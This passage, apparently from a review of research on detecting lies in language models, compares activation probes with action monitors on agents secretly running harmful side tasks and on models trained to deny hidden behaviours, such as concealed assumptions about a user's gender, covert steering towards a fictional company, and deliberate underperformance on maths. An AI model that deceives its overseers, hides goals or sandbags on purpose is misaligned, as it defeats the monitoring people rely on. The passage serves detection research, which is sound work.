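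Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on 163,016 conversations, labelled by whether the model's last message contained something it had reason to know was false. They then tested the probes on agents that had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on the benchmark SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. After the side task began, the best probe on the large model Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3 did, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

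Some of their probes read one token and others read many tokens and layers. On most of the larger models, the AUROCs of all the designs were within 0.05 of each other, so a single position after the question held most of the usable signal. The exception was Kimi K3, where the probes that read many tokens scored 0.98, compared with 0.89 for the linear single-token probe and 0.94 for a nonlinear single-token probe.

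The researchers set the 1% threshold using the test data itself, so a monitor in real use might do worse. In BashArena, the long runs caused false alarms unless the question was specifically about a hidden side task.

Pooling inside the model weakens as the input grows, but more slowly than a plain average. *LongGuard* (2026) measured this in six models that judge whether a text contains unsafe content. As the input grew from about 250 to 32,000 tokens, the attention that the deciding token gave to an unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. With equal weights, it would have fallen by a factor of 128. When repeated throughout the longer text, the passage received more attention than it did in the short one, so the drop came from competition with harmless text and not from length alone.

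### A missing cue or an unreadable one

When a probe fails to flag a lie, the model's vectors may contain no sign of it, or the probe may be measuring the wrong direction. If a second probe detects the lie from the same vectors, they must contain a sign of it. A sign may be present even when every available probe fails, because a better probe might detect it.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probe designs and found that many detected things that usually accompany truth instead of truth itself. They used three tests to separate the two. In one, a model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. Another test made false answers more likely than true ones, and the third gave the model a character who held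 a false belief. Every earlier probe failed at least one test. A new linear probe, whose training data included true answers that broke instructions, passed all three. A linear probe could therefore detect truth, but the earlier training data had taught the other probes to use something else.

Cooney and colleagues tested models trained to lie about a hidden behaviour. One model assumed that every user was female and used this in its answers, but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only examples in which the model's written reasoning showed that it held the belief. On lies that a prompt had requested, the Apollo probe had a median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) of 0.85. On the trained liars, this fell to 0.52, about the same as guessing. They also trained a new probe on the model's answer to a question such as "did you lie?",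 and its accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

Part of the loss came from the thresholds. The Apollo probe's AUROC on the trained liars was still 0.75, so it tended to rank lies above honest replies, but a threshold set on ordinary conversations no longer separated them. The researchers also instructed a model that had not been trained to lie to behave the same way about gender. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was again no better than chance, while the follow-up probe's was 0.85. The model could therefore produce a readable cue that the Apollo probe missed. But the follow-up probe reads a later token, and the follow-up question may cause the model to compute something its vectors did not contain during the original reply.

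Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested seven of the same kinds of trained liar and one new kind, using the larger dataset and a probe that uses activations from many tokens and layers. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that concealed an assumption about gender. This suggests that in many of the earlier failures, the cue was present but was missed. As in the earlier comparison of decoders, the model's output scores did about as well. The difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

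For the eighth model, which deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English, the problem looks more like a missing cue. The probe's AUROC was 0.63 when the model denied the behaviour, but 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of it. Hollinsworth and colleagues infer that, without the example, the model may not have believed it behaved this way, so its denial would not have been a lie by their definition.

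They found a similar dependence on context in the model they trained themselves. When the system prompt described the user as a business customer, the model steered its answers about computing hardware towards a fictional company and denied doing so. For users on the free tier, it behaved like the original model. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the probe flagged 94% of the false denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. The weights were the same in both cases, so a low score in one conversation does not rule out a hidden goal that becomes active in another.
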